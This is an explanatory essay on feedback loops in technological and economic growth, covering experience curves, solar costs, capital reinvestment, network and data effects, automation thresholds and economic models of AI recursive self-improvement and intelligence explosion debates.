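Suppose b is 0.32, d is 5% and a is zero. Costs would fall 1.6% a year if customers did not respond to price, but 3.1% a year with an elasticity of 1.5.

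### Experience or the passage of time

Sahal pointed out in 1979 that if production grows exponentially, Wright's law implies that costs fall exponentially over time. Cumulative production then grows at a steady rate g, and costs fall at the rate b · g, where b is the exponent in Wright's law. For example, if cumulative production grows 25% a year and each doubling reduces costs by 20%, costs fall 6.9% a year. Someone who plotted only cost against time would see a version of Moore's Law and might conclude that progress depended on time rather than production.

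Nagy, Farmer and colleagues tested this on 62 technologies, from transistors to beer, with 10 to 39 years of data for each, in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013). They fitted several formulas to the data up to a given year and compared the forecasts with later costs. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, but an exponential trend in time was almost as good. Cumulative production had grown roughly exponentially in almost every case, and the learning exponents closely matched those implied by Sahal's reasoning.

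Nagy and colleagues also tried Nordhaus's formula, which allows for both experience and time. It fitted past data well but forecast so badly that they dropped it from the comparison. Experience and time had moved together, so the data could not separate their effects. Even irregular production does not help much to separate them. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) explains that cumulative production is a running total, so it smooths out yearly fluctuations and still looks exponential.

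This can cause a large mistake. Suppose that experience has no effect, and costs fall 10% a year because of discoveries made elsewhere. If the elasticity is one and outside demand grows 5% a year, sales grow about 15% a year. A graph of cost against cumulative production would then show costs falling by 37% with each doubling. A government might wrongly conclude from this that it could make the product cheaper by buying more of it, when in fact the lower costs caused the additional sales.

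To avoid this problem, Lafond and colleagues studied American military production during the Second World War. The armed forces ordered what they needed for the war largely regardless of price, so lower costs were not the main reason for higher production. Production also rose quickly and then fell, which makes the effect of experience easier to distinguish from the effect of time. Ford began making its M-20 armoured car in May 1943, reached 400 a month by September and had cut production sharply by the following spring. The labour needed for each car kept falling after the peak, as one would expect if it depends on the total number built.

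They assembled 152 monthly records of labour productivity in making ships, aircraft and vehicles. When they considered only experience, each doubling of experience reduced the labour per unit by about 20%, the figure Wright had found. Their preferred analysis also allowed for a time trend, which lowered the reduction to about 13%. Experience explained about two thirds of the improvement in these records. But in separate data on the costs of more than 500 products, each doubling reduced costs by only about 4%, and time explained around 60% of the improvement. They concluded overall that experience and time mattered about equally, and the version published as *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (2022) still gives them roughly similar weight.

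This is much better evidence than an ordinary learning curve that higher production causes lower costs, but it also makes a self-sustaining loop less likely. For learning to sustain itself, the elasticity would have to be about five if each doubling really reduces costs by 13%, and about 18 if it reduces them by 4%. The effect of experience also varied greatly between products. An earlier study of Boeing's B-17 bombers found that productivity stopped improving when production slowed, although Lafond and colleagues did not see this pattern in their data as a whole.

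The wartime figures do not show whether workers learned through practice or companies did more research as production grew. *Applying endogenous learning models in energy system optimization* (2021) warns that a learning curve based only on production attributes all the savings from R&D to production. When an industry spends a constant share of revenue on research, its production and research budget tend to grow together, so its learning curve already includes much of the improvement from research funded by growing revenue. Adding the full effect of that research to the curve would count the same improvement twice.

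If learning and research reduce costs independently, their loop strengths add up to b · ε + r · (ε − 1). With b = 0.2, r = 1 and an elasticity ε of 1.4, learning contributes 0.28 and research 0.4. The total of 0.68 is well below one, but it roughly triples the rate of progress that outside demand alone would support.

### Solar panels

In solar power, learning by doing may require much more demand than falling prices would create. Using data from 1977 to 2009, Nagy and colleagues forecast that electricity from home solar systems would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020 and 2 cents in 2030, with a range of 0.4 to 11 cents for 2030. If costs fall only through learning by doing, by 20% with each doubling of cumulative production, a drop from 6 to 2 cents requires cumulative production to grow about 30-fold. With a price elasticity of 1.5, the lower price would increase annual sales only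 about fivefold. The rest of the growth would have to come from other sources, such as subsidies or rising demand for electricity.

But the elasticity can change, because solar power competes with other ways of generating electricity. *FTT:Power* (2012), a model of the world's power sector, describes how new technologies first need government research funding and subsidies because investors choose the cheapest option. Once they become competitive, an "avalanche effect" can follow, in which more sales lead to more learning and still more sales. If solar power fell from 6 to 5 cents, roughly what Nagy and colleagues gave as the cost of coal power, and its sales quadrupled as a result, the elasticity over that range would be 7.6. With a 20% cost reduction per doubling, the loop strength would be about 2.4.

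This could make growth hyperbolic for a while, but only until solar power had replaced most of the generation it could replace. Further price cuts would then win few new customers, and the loop strength would fall below one. Panels produce nothing at night, so how much generation solar power can replace depends partly on the cost of storing electricity, which the forecast leaves out.

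## Capital reinvestment and network effects

Companies spend revenue on machines as well as research. More machines produce more output, and part of that output buys still more machines. If nothing else changes, output levels off. Reinvestment can sustain or accelerate growth when it is combined with research and with machines that do people's work.

### A constant investment rate

In 1956 the economist Robert Solow modelled an economy that invests a fixed share of its output in capital, meaning machines, buildings and equipment. Some capital wears out each year, so the stock grows at

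growth rate of K = i · Y/K − d

Here K is capital, Y is output, i is the investment share and d is the fraction of capital that wears out each year. If i and d are constant, growth depends on how much output each unit of capital produces.

If the workforce and technology stay the same, each new machine adds less output than the one before, because there are fewer people to operate each machine. Economists usually model output as proportional to K^α, where K is the amount of capital and α is roughly the share of income that goes to capital owners. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) puts that share at 42% for American private business in 2023. The table below compares an α of 0.4 with an α of 1. In both cases, the economy invests 20% of its output, loses 5% of its capital each year, and starts with one unit of capital and one of output.

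| Capital | Output if α = 0.4 | Growth of capital if α = 0.4 | Growth of capital if α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 15% | 15% |
| 2 | 1.32 | 8.2% | 15% |
| 4 | 1.74 | 3.7% | 15% |
| 8 | 2.30 | 0.7% | 15% |
| 10.1 | 2.52 | 0% | 15% |

With an α of 0.4, the economy eventually spends its entire investment on replacing worn-out machines, and growth stops. If it invested 40% of its output instead of 20%, output would still level off, but at 4 instead of 2.52. With an α of one, capital has constant returns, like the bonds in the parable, and a constant investment rate produces steady exponential growth. In the equation for capital in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari, 2025), only returns above one can make the stock grow to infinity in finite time, whatever the reinvestment rate.

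Constant returns are plausible if machines can replace workers, because additional machines then don't need more people to operate them. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, point out that a machine's productivity is then the number of new machines it can build in a year. Capital grows exponentially if that number is fixed, but growth accelerates if research keeps raising it. For example, the number of machines might double in one year and triple in the next.

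Natural resources could prevent this acceleration because nobody can build more land. In the version of the model that Trammell and Korinek prefer, output then grows at the rate of technological progress divided by the share of income that goes to whatever cannot be accumulated. Today that is mainly labour, which receives about two thirds of income, so progress of 1% a year supports growth of 1.5% a year if the workforce is constant. If machines replaced workers and only natural resources were fixed, with 5% of income, growth would still be exponential, but the same progress would support a rate of 20% a year.

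### Reinvestment in both machines and research

In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson and colleagues combine this economic loop with research that gets harder. The logic is easiest to follow in an economy with a single technology, a constant population, and constant shares of output going to investment and research:

Y = A · K^α · L^(1−α)

growth rate of A = δ · K^γ · A^(−β)

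Here L is the number of workers. The new exponent γ (gamma) is the percentage by which research speeds up when it has 1% more capital, such as laboratory equipment and computers. The constant δ now includes the number of researchers and the share of capital they use.

Suppose technology improves by 1%. Output rises by 1% straight away, and the economy invests part of the increase. The additional capital raises output again, which pays for more capital, until both have risen by 1 ÷ (1 − α) percent. With an α of 0.4, that is 1.67%. The extra capital speeds up research by γ times as much, while the better technology makes research harder by β percent. Growth therefore accelerates if γ ÷ (1 − α) is greater than β, or

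β(1 − α) < γ

Ordinary values are far from this. With Bloom and colleagues' β of about 3.1 for the American economy and a γ of 0.1, the left side is 3.1 × 0.6 = 1.86 and the right side is 0.1, so the loop strength is 0.1 ÷ 1.86, or about 0.05. Even if research used only capital and doubling its capital doubled its speed, γ would be only 1.

The loop still adds to growth when the population is rising. If the population grows 1% a year and labour accounts for the other 90% of research, technology grows 0.34% a year, compared with 0.32% if research used only labour. Neither the investment share nor the research share appears in the condition or in these growth rates, so increasing either one raises the level of technology but not its long-run growth rate.

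A β of 0.2, the estimate for chips, would bring the left side down to 0.12, very close to the threshold. But a 1% increase in transistor density raises national output by much less than 1%, so we can't simply put the value for chips into an equation for the whole economy.

Davidson and colleagues' general result covers any number of technologies and kinds of capital. As Cunningham and colleagues explain it, the calculation starts from a matrix, a table of how much each technology or kind of capital speeds up the growth of every other. The matrix's dominant eigenvalue measures how strongly these effects together amplify a change. If it is greater than one, growth accelerates by itself. If it is exactly one, again a knife-edge case, growth is exponential even with a constant population. If it is less than one, steady growth needs a growing population or some other outside input.

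Jones and Tonetti give the growth rate for one model of this kind, which also holds the research and investment shares constant. With Φ (phi) as the loop strength and n as population growth, income per person eventually grows at

Φ · n ÷ (1 − Φ)

With population growth of 1% a year, a loop strength of 0.5 gives growth of 1% a year, 0.9 gives 9%, and 0.95 gives 19%. At a loop strength of 1, the formula gives no steady growth rate because any population growth makes the economy accelerate.

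### Sectors that speed up each other's research

The term "network effect" has two different meanings. In an innovation network, progress in one sector makes research in another more productive. For example, faster chips let software researchers run more experiments, and better design software helps engineers develop the next chips. In a demand-side network, such as a telephone system, each additional user makes the product more valuable to the others.

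For an innovation network of two sectors, let s₁₂ be the percentage by which the first sector's technology eventually improves when the second sector's improves by 1%, and s₂₁ the effect in the other direction. (These have nothing to do with the R&D share s.) An improvement of 1% in the first sector improves the second by s₂₁ percent, which improves the first by another s₁₂ · s₂₁ percent, and so on. The effects die out if

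s₁₂ · s₂₁ < 1

If the product is below one, both sectors settle into balanced growth as long as their outside inputs grow steadily. If it is exactly one, they can grow exponentially without growth in those inputs, and if it is above one, growth accelerates.

These numbers depend on how fast research gets harder. With a β of 0.2 for chips, software that speeds up chip research by 0.3% eventually improves chips by 0.3% ÷ 0.2 = 1.5%. The following table assumes that a 1% improvement in chips eventually improves software by 0.5%, and that each sector would grow 1% a year from outside inputs alone.

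| Speed-up of chip research from 1% better software | s₁₂ · s₂₁ | Growth of chips | Growth of software |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1% a year | 1.5% a year |
| 0.2% | 0.5 | 4% a year | 3% a year |
| 0.3% | 0.75 | 10% a year | 6% a year |
| 0.4% | 1 | accelerates | accelerates |

A modest change in one link can greatly change the growth of both sectors. A network also makes it harder to tell whether an industry depends on progress that originates outside it. In the third row, most of software's 6% annual improvement is a response to better chips, but someone who studied only the chips might conclude that they needed software to improve at that rate independently.

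In their earlier *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, Davidson and colleagues put the chance that a feedback loop sustains accelerating progress by itself at about 50% for software, 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production. The last is closest to Solow's model, because it consists of making more chips instead of better ones. If AI systems built and ran chip factories, the factories' output could help to produce more factories, and capital would have nearly constant returns. The percentages are the authors' judgements, not estimates from data, but the order makes sense because making another copy of an existing chip doesn't get harder in the way that improving it does.

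### Products that gain value from their users

According to Metcalfe's law, named after the network engineer Robert Metcalfe, the value of a network is proportional to the square of the number of its users. The law is based on the number of pairs that users can form, which is n(n − 1)/2 for n users. Ten users can form 45 pairs and twenty can form 190, so doubling the number of users roughly quadruples the number of pairs.

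But most people would never use most of these connections. The mathematician Andrew Odlyzko and colleagues therefore proposed that value grows only as n times the logarithm of n. Under this rule, if a network grows from one million users to two million, its total value rises 2.1-fold instead of fourfold, and value per user rises by 5% instead of doubling.

This difference affects how a company grows when it reinvests. Suppose its revenue is proportional to the network's value, and it spends a constant share of that revenue on attracting users, at a fixed cost per new user. Under Metcalfe's law, the number of users, n, grows at a rate proportional to n², so growth is hyperbolic. Under Odlyzko's, the rate is proportional to n · log n, which gives the growth between exponential and hyperbolic described in the first section. If revenue per user were constant, growth would be exponential.

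None of these patterns can last, because a network eventually runs out of people to add. A service with four billion users can double only once more in a world of eight billion, whichever law is right. New users also become more expensive to attract once the most eager people have joined. When the number of users stops growing, the network can become more valuable only if its users find more to do with it.

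Network effects can thus greatly strengthen the revenue loop for some years, especially for a young product that attracts many users as it improves. But they do not make research easier, and a company may be unable to charge for all the value it creates.

### Data that improve the product

Users also generate data, which a company can use to improve its product. In *A Model of the Data Economy*, Farboodi and Veldkamp (2026) describe a loop in which a firm with more data makes better products, so it produces and sells more, which generates more data. Firms in the model use data to predict the best way to produce something. Because the best way keeps changing, old data gradually become less useful.

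The loop is strongest when data are scarce. A new firm can be stuck for some time because it has too little data to make a good product and too few sales to collect more. It may sell at a loss or give its product away because each transaction provides data that will be valuable later. Farboodi and Veldkamp compare this with Amazon, which lost $2.8 billion before it became profitable. Once the firm has enough data, it grows quickly, then more slowly, following an S-shaped curve.

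Growth slows partly because additional data reduce errors by less and less. In the simplest case, doubling the amount of data halves the average squared error of a prediction. If that error starts at 1, the first doubling reduces it by 0.5. After ten doublings it is about 0.001, and more data can reduce it by at most that much. Some events are also impossible to predict with any amount of data.

Knowledge also becomes outdated faster as a firm accumulates more of it. Farboodi and Veldkamp measure knowledge by its precision, which is one divided by the average squared error. Suppose the best technique drifts each period by a random amount with a variance of 0.05. A firm with a precision of 1 then loses 5% of its knowledge in a period, one with a precision of 10 loses 33%, and one with a precision of 100 loses 83%. No firm can carry a precision of more than 20 into the next period. Physical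 capital in Solow's model loses the same percentage at any size, so data accumulation levels off even more strongly than capital accumulation.

Farboodi and Veldkamp conclude that data alone cannot sustain growth in the long run, except when firms use the data in research, which can create new techniques instead of only identifying the best existing one. For AI companies, it therefore matters whether user data only help them adapt a product to customers or also help them invent better methods.

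### How automation strengthens the loops

The capital loop was weak in the single-technology example because capital did only a small part of the research. AI could change this by taking over tasks from people in both research and the production of goods. Consider an economy with a fixed population and three technologies: software (S), computer hardware (H) and everything else (A). The amount of work AI can do is proportional to S · H · K, where K is now the number of computers. A 1% increase in any of these three factors therefore increases the amount of work by 1%.

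Let f_Y be the share of tasks that AI does in producing goods, and f_S, f_H and f_A its shares in the three kinds of research. Suppose also that 1% more AI work speeds up each activity by its share f, so a share of 20% gives a speed-up of 0.2%. Each field of research also has its own β. If the amount of AI work rises by 1%, four things follow:

- Production rises by f_Y percent, and a constant investment rate eventually raises the number of computers by the same percentage.
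- General technology improves by f_A/β_A percent, which also raises output and the number of computers.
- Software improves by f_S/β_S percent.
- Hardware improves by f_H/β_H percent.

Together these increase the amount of AI work again. Growth accelerates if the total increase is more than the original 1%:

f_Y + f_A/β_A + f_S/β_S + f_H/β_H > 1

Bloom and colleagues' estimates give a β of 0.2 for hardware and 3.1 for general technology. If we assume a β of one for software, a given share of automation counts five times as much in hardware research as in software research or production, and about a third as much in general research.

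| Where AI does the work | Total weight | Share of tasks needed |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware research only | 5 | 20% |
| Hardware and software research | 5 + 1 = 6 | 17% |
| All research and production | 5 + 1 + 0.32 + 1 = 7.32 | between 13% and 14% |

These thresholds are surprisingly low, mainly because of the high estimated return to chip research. Computers have long done part of the work in chip design, so some of this loop already exists. But if doubling chip research eventually improved chips by two doublings instead of five, the thresholds would rise to 50%, 33% and 23%. The estimate of five doublings is based on transistor density, which is a weak basis for such a sensitive result, particularly since density no longer improves as fast as it did.

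Davidson and colleagues simulate an economy in which AI does all software research and 5% of the tasks in other sectors. They calibrate the simulation to trends in AI progress, and growth becomes infinite within six years. The condition above helps explain why so little automation elsewhere is enough. With a β of one, full automation of software research contributes exactly one, which puts the economy on the knife-edge. The other sectors add 0.05 × 6.32 = 0.32, for a total of 1.32.

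The six years also depend on how fast AI is improving at the start. If we treat 1.32 as a rough value for the exponent p from the first section, a technology that starts out improving 50% a year reaches infinity in about six years. One that starts at 2% a year takes more than 150 years, so a loop that is explosive in theory can still be irrelevant in practice for several generations.

Cunningham and colleagues point out that an economy could also accelerate without any progress in AI algorithms. More capable AI raises output, which pays for more computing power to train still more capable AI. A single company that reinvests in this way can buy more chips without noticeably raising their price. But if every AI company reinvests at once, they bid up the price of chips and electricity, and the same share of revenue buys less.

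### Bottlenecks between tasks

The condition assumes that AI's contribution to research stays at the same percentage however much work AI does. Many economists doubt this because the tasks in research and production often can't replace one another. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) gives the example that computers can invert a matrix almost instantly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert. Jones calls such tasks weak links and argues that the vast majority of them must be automated before growth accelerates.

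For example, suppose a chip research project takes 100 days. Computers work for 20 of them and people for the other 80, and neither can start a task before the other has finished. The table shows what happens as the computers get faster.

| Speed of computers | Computer days | Human days | Computers' share of the time | Loop strength from chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 80 | 20% | 1 |
| 10 | 2 | 80 | 2.4% | 0.12 |
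| 100 | 0.2 | 80 | 0.25% | 0.01 |

At first, a 1% increase in the computers' speed makes the project 0.2% faster, which is enough for the loop to sustain itself. Once the computers are ten times as fast, another 1% increase makes the project only 0.024% faster, and the loop has almost disappeared. Even with infinitely fast computers, the project would still take 80 days.

The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one task can replace another. It is zero if tasks must be done in fixed proportions and one in the automation condition above. In the chip project it is 0.5. Jones and Tonetti assume 0.3 and calculate that GDP would rise by less than a fifth if machines became infinitely good at tasks that now make up a third of GDP, roughly half of all the work people do. With an elasticity of 0.5, GDP would rise by half, and with 0.75 it would more than triple.

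Davidson and colleagues reply that bottlenecks do not overturn their result if AI takes over new tasks fast enough. They are right, but this condition is demanding in the chip project. To keep their share of the time at 20%, computers would have to do 71 of the original 100 days' work once they were ten times as fast, and 96 once they were a hundred times as fast. The result then depends on how quickly AI can learn the remaining tasks, which we cannot infer from the strength of the original loop.

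Bottlenecks can slow growth, but they may also attract investment in removing them, because the tasks that hold up everything else are also the most profitable to automate. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) models AI that learns each task from data. If tasks are hard to substitute for one another, investment flows towards tasks with little data, and automation eventually reaches all of them. If tasks are easier to substitute, investment may instead concentrate on those that already have plenty of data, which then accumulate even more, while automation of the others stalls.

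Jones and Tonetti simulate both forces together, with constant shares of output going to research and to investment. Their first version continues the past pattern of automation in American business and has a loop strength of 0.95. Growth eventually reaches 19% a year, but it rises so slowly that it is only about 2.5% in 2075. In 2060, people are just 13% richer than if growth had stayed constant. The second version assumes that machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, which raises the loop strength to 2.06. Income then becomes infinite before 2060, unless people must always do some tasks. If 3% of tasks can never be automated, growth in both versions eventually falls to about 0.5% a year, the assumed rate at which people get better at their work.

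The contrast between the two versions depends on data that are hard to trust. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to estimate which tasks had been automated and when, a measurement they call heroic. If automation had proceeded at half the estimated rate, machines' productivity at a given task would have grown 0.1 percentage points a year faster than people's, instead of 3.6. The simulations are good evidence that strong loops can take decades to show up in national growth, but much weaker evidence of how strong the loops are.

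Estimates for AI research itself also conflict. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) uses data from four leading AI companies between 2014 and 2024 to estimate whether researchers' work can replace computing power. The result depends on whether the model accounts for the growing size of the most advanced experiments. When it does, the elasticity of substitution is close to zero, so more research labour would achieve little without more computing power. That would be a serious problem for a feedback loop that runs only through software, but less so when companies also reinvest in computers, because that spending expands the scarce input. Reinvestment cannot relieve a shortage of human judgement in the same way.

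### When people choose how much to invest

A constant investment rate is a simplifying assumption, and companies would presumably invest more if they expected AI to be very profitable. In *GATE* (2025), a model from the research group Epoch AI, an imaginary planner instead decides each year how much of the world's output to consume and how much to invest in computers, AI research and other capital. The planner tries to maximize the total value people get from consumption over time, giving less weight to later consumption.

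The planner in *GATE* can therefore raise investment before the benefits of AI arrive, which a fixed rule would not do. Bottlenecks between tasks, limits on energy and the extra cost of expanding factories and data centres quickly all restrain this response. In the basic version, the planner knows the future, which real investors do not. Users can add uncertainty about what AI will be able to do, which may reduce investment, and can also assume that investors ignore the benefits of their research to others. *GATE* leaves out the supply of data and all technological progress outside AI, so it can't be used to test every loop in this section.

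If people can choose how much to save, they might also save less as they become richer, and so prevent an explosion. Trammell and Korinek think this is unlikely. When machines become more productive, the return on investment rises, which makes people richer but also gives them a stronger reason to save. With the preferences economists usually assume, the savings rate may fall, but not fast enough to stop growth from accelerating. For it to fall that fast, people would have to become less and less willing to postpone consumption as their incomes rose.

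For example, suppose machines have replaced workers and never wear out, and a machine can produce 10% of its own value in a year. If people invest 20% of output, capital grows 2% a year. If research then doubles the productivity of machines every decade and people are still investing 20%, capital grows 4% a year after one decade and 8% after two. To keep growth at 2%, people would have to cut the share they invest to 10% and then to 5%. In semi-endogenous theory, by contrast, the research share has to keep rising.

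## Whether recursive self-improvement could run at a steady rate

AI systems already do part of the research that produces better AI systems. According to *When AI builds itself* (2026), the AI developer Anthropic delegates a growing share of its development work to its own models, which speeds the work up. Anthropic does not yet call this recursive self-improvement, because it reserves the term for a system that can design and build its successor on its own. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, notes that some people use the term for any feedback from one model's abilities to the development of the next, and others only for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential. The broad meaning is more useful here, because it leaves open whether progress fades, stays steady or accelerates.

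### Software that does its own research

Suppose AI can do everything that a human AI researcher does. The amount of research labour then depends on how much computing hardware a company uses for research (C) and on how efficient its software is. The technology level A can stand for this efficiency, measured by how much research labour one unit of hardware delivers. Research labour L is then

L = C · A

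Twice as much hardware can run twice as many AI researchers, and so can software that needs half as much computing for each of them. If labour is the only research input, putting C · A in place of R in the equation for progress gives

dA/dt = δ · (C · A)^λ · A^(1−β) = δ · C^λ · A^(1+λ−β)

With fixed hardware, the exponent p is 1 + λ − β. It exceeds one when λ is greater than β, or equivalently when the returns to research, r, are above one. Software then improves faster and faster. Progress slows if r is below one and stays steady only if r is exactly one. For example, if λ is one and r is 2, each doubling of efficiency takes 0.71 times as long as the last. With the same λ, each doubling takes 1.19 times as long as the last if r is 0.8, and twice as long if r is 0.5.

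Ord points out that this model describes an explosion in labour rather than intelligence, since the AI researchers become cheaper to run but no more intelligent. Companies can also use AI research to make their AI systems more intelligent, and would presumably choose the best mix of lower running costs and greater intelligence. The model may therefore understate how fast AI could improve.

### Steady growth with more hardware

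Models of self-improvement often hold hardware fixed, on the grounds that software could improve much faster than companies can add chips. But if r is below one, growing hardware changes the result. In the long run, software grows at r times the growth of research input. Research input is now C · A, which grows at g_C + g_A, where g_C is the growth rate of hardware. This means that g_A = r · (g_C + g_A), and solving for g_A gives

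g_A = r · g_C ÷ (1 − r)

Suppose hardware doubles every year. If r is 0.5, the additional hardware alone would double software efficiency 0.5 times a year. The better software adds researchers, who contribute another 0.25 doublings, which lead to another 0.125, and so on, for a total of one doubling a year. If r is 0.8, the series is 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.512 + …, which totals four doublings a year. The table compares this with the case where the researchers are human and their number doubles every year.

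| r | Human researchers | AI researchers, hardware doubling every year | AI researchers, fixed hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 doublings a year | 1 doubling a year | fades |
| 0.8 | 0.8 doublings a year | 4 doublings a year | fades |
| 1 | 1 doubling a year | accelerates | steady |
| 1.25 | 1.25 doublings a year | hyperbolic | hyperbolic |

Progress can therefore run at a steady rate for any r below one, as long as hardware grows at a steady rate. If software improves faster than the rate in the formula, research gets harder faster than the number of researchers grows, and progress slows down again.

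But the steady rate lasts only as long as hardware keeps growing. With λ equal to one, if hardware stopped growing in either of the first two rows, software's growth rate would halve within about 17 months and keep falling.

Software progress also takes time to reach its new rate. Suppose r is 0.8, λ is one, and AI takes over from human researchers when efficiency is doubling 0.8 times a year. Progress would speed up to two doublings a year after two years and 3.6 after about five, then level off at four. Those first five years might look like the start of an explosion, even though r stayed below one.

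A company that spends a constant share of its revenue on research hardware can add hardware as fast as its revenue grows relative to the price of computing. Better software may also increase its revenue. If n is the growth in hardware that would happen anyway and η is the revenue elasticity, the steady rate becomes

g_A = r · n ÷ (1 − r · (1 + η))

so the loop strength is r · (1 + η). At an r of 0.5, the loop can sustain itself if each 1% improvement in software raises revenue by 1%. At an r of 0.8, revenue has to rise by only 0.25%. A constant share of revenue can thus turn a loop that would fade with fixed hardware into one that accelerates.

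80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* describes how this might work. Twice as many chips can run twice as many copies of a model, which might earn almost twice as much, and the company can then buy more chips. The charity regards the evidence for this loop as stronger than the evidence for the software loop. However, revenue keeps pace with the number of copies only if the price of their work does not fall, which becomes less likely as every AI company expands.

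Hardware spending also cannot outgrow the economy forever. If hardware doubles every year and its price falls by 30%, spending has to grow 40% a year. Starting at 1% of world GDP, with GDP growing 3% a year, it would reach 100% in 15 years. Hardware could still grow afterwards if chips kept getting cheaper, but it would grow more slowly, and the steady rate of software progress would fall as a result.

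### The case for acceleration

The statistician I. J. Good gave the classic argument for acceleration in 1965. He imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that surpasses every human at all intellectual work. Because designing machines is intellectual work, this machine could design a better one, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow.

The argument shows that there would be a loop, but not how strong it would be. If the machine designed a successor 10% better than itself, which designed one 5% better, and the gains kept halving, the process would end with a machine only about 21% better than the first.

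The philosopher David Chalmers named the missing premise the proportionality thesis. It holds that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems (quoted in Cunningham, 2026, *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*). If so, each machine might be 10% better than the last, making the tenth successor 2.6 times as good as the first machine. This growth is exponential at a steady rate only if every machine takes equally long to design. For growth to accelerate, each machine must take less time to design than the last or improve on it by a larger percentage.

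Human engineers have doubled the speed of computers about every 18 months while their own brains stayed the same. *Sustained Strong Recursion* presents a thought experiment in which the engineers are themselves software running on the chips they design, with robots that speed up along with them. After the first 18 months, they would think twice as fast and need only 9 months for the next doubling. The one after that would take 4.5 months, and so on, so computing speed would reach infinity after 36 months.

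Yudkowsky did not expect this to happen, partly because physics limits how fast computers can be. He used the scenario to show the difference between using computers and running on them. If Intel's engineers had received computers from ten years in the future, Yudkowsky guessed, the next doubling might have taken 17 months instead of 18. If the engineers ran on chips six doublings ahead of their own, they would work 64 times as fast. Even if they then experienced ten years without any progress in chip technology, only about two months would pass for everyone else.

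The calculation leaves out the growth in research effort that Moore's Law required. By Bloom and colleagues' estimates, each doubling of chip density takes about 1.15 times as much research as the last. Allowing for this, successive doublings would take 18, 10.3, 5.9 and 3.4 months, and so on, and the whole series would take about 42 months instead of 36. The increasing difficulty of chip research therefore doesn't defeat the argument, but the assumption that robots, experiments and factories would all speed up along with the engineers is much less secure.

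### The case for a steady rate

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) recalls asking the inventor Ray Kurzweil about a graph in which Moore's Law continued at its usual pace even after computers had become a billion times as powerful as a human brain. Kurzweil replied that Moore's Law would continue because of the superintelligent machines. His reply suggests that the difficulty of improving chips might grow at the same rate as the ability of their designers. If each doubling took twice as much research as the last, but the researchers also worked twice as fast each time, every doubling would still take 18 months.

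Yudkowsky replied that there was no reason to expect such a match, and asked whether minds that could do a year's thinking in 31 seconds would need another 18 months to produce their next generation of chips. He also noted that Kurzweil was answering on the spot and may have changed his mind since.

In the model, Kurzweil's reply requires r to be exactly one. Chips were far from that. If each doubling had taken twice as much research as the last, research would have had to grow 35% a year to keep density growing at 35%, but Bloom and colleagues estimate that it grew only about 7%. Kurzweil's conclusion could still be partly right for AI software, because growth can be steady with r below one if hardware keeps growing. But growth would probably not continue at the old rate. In the earlier example with an r of 0.8, it is five times the old rate.

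Robin Hanson's objection that a loop of growth factors need not make growth accelerate does not rule out very fast growth. In a 2008 article that Cunningham quotes, Hanson suggested that the world economy, which then doubled about every 15 years, might come to double in a week to a month. Yudkowsky attributes to Hanson, without confirmation, the view that AI would raise the growth rate gradually because no single AI could contribute more than a tiny part of the world's research. This is a good argument against one machine suddenly outpacing everyone else, but a weaker one against acceleration, because millions of AI systems could together make up most of the world's researchers.

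In a 2018 Princeton CITP blog post, *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, the computer scientist Ed Felten gave a more general reason to rule out faster-than-exponential growth: virtually nothing in nature or human society grows that way over time. In a second CITP post, he called exponential growth the obvious hypothesis for machine intelligence. The AI researcher Paul Christiano objected in the comments that the growth rate of the human population had risen a thousandfold, from 0.001% a year to 0.01%, 0.1% and finally 1%, though he agreed that growth rates cannot rise forever.

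Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, made a more recent case for steady growth on the Dwarkesh Podcast in October 2025. He described recursive self-improvement as "business as usual" because engineers have long used compilers, search engines and code editors to build better software, and AI assistants continue that trend. He could find no effect of even computers or smartphones on the growth rate of GDP, which he attributed to new technologies spreading slowly and their effects averaging out. He therefore expected AI to help keep growth at about 2% a year rather than raise it.

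The podcast's host, Dwarkesh Patel, replied that growth had already jumped once, from about 0.2% to 2% a year in the Industrial Revolution. He argued that AI differs from earlier tools because it can replace labour itself, so billions of AI workers would resemble billions more people. Karpathy doubted the quality of the early records and thought that Patel was assuming a sudden jump to fully capable AI. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, objects in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy* that Karpathy's response partly denies the premise of the question, that AI can do everything people can.

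The model can resolve part of this disagreement. Suppose r is 0.8, hardware and human research staff both double every year, and AI contributes a fixed share of research.

| Share of research done by AI | Doublings of software efficiency per year |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.8 |
| 20% | 0.95 |
| 50% | 1.3 |
| 90% | 2.9 |
| 100% | 4 |

Automating the first fifth of research speeds up progress so little that the change would be hard to notice, while automating the last tenth adds more than one doubling a year. Karpathy's historical evidence comes from technologies that automated small parts of research, so it is a poor guide to what would happen if AI did nearly all the research. The evidence is a better reason to doubt that AI will soon do that much. GDP is also an indirect measure of AI progress, because AI could improve rapidly for years before most companies found ways to use it.

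### The case for fading

In a second post for Princeton CITP, Felten observes that chess programs gained Elo points at a steady rate for over 30 years while both computing power and algorithms improved exponentially. If designing machines is like playing chess, an exponential increase in a machine's intelligence brings only a linear increase in its ability to design other machines. Intelligence would then rise at a rate proportional to its own logarithm. By the time it had grown from 1,000 to 1,000,000 units, its absolute growth rate would only have doubled, and its percentage growth rate would have fallen 500-fold.

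The result depends on using Elo, a logarithmic scale, instead of the odds of winning. We can't learn from chess which of the two scales corresponds to skill at designing AI. We can avoid the problem by measuring how much research a given amount of computing produces, as the L = C · A model does, but then we can't estimate r from the chess record.

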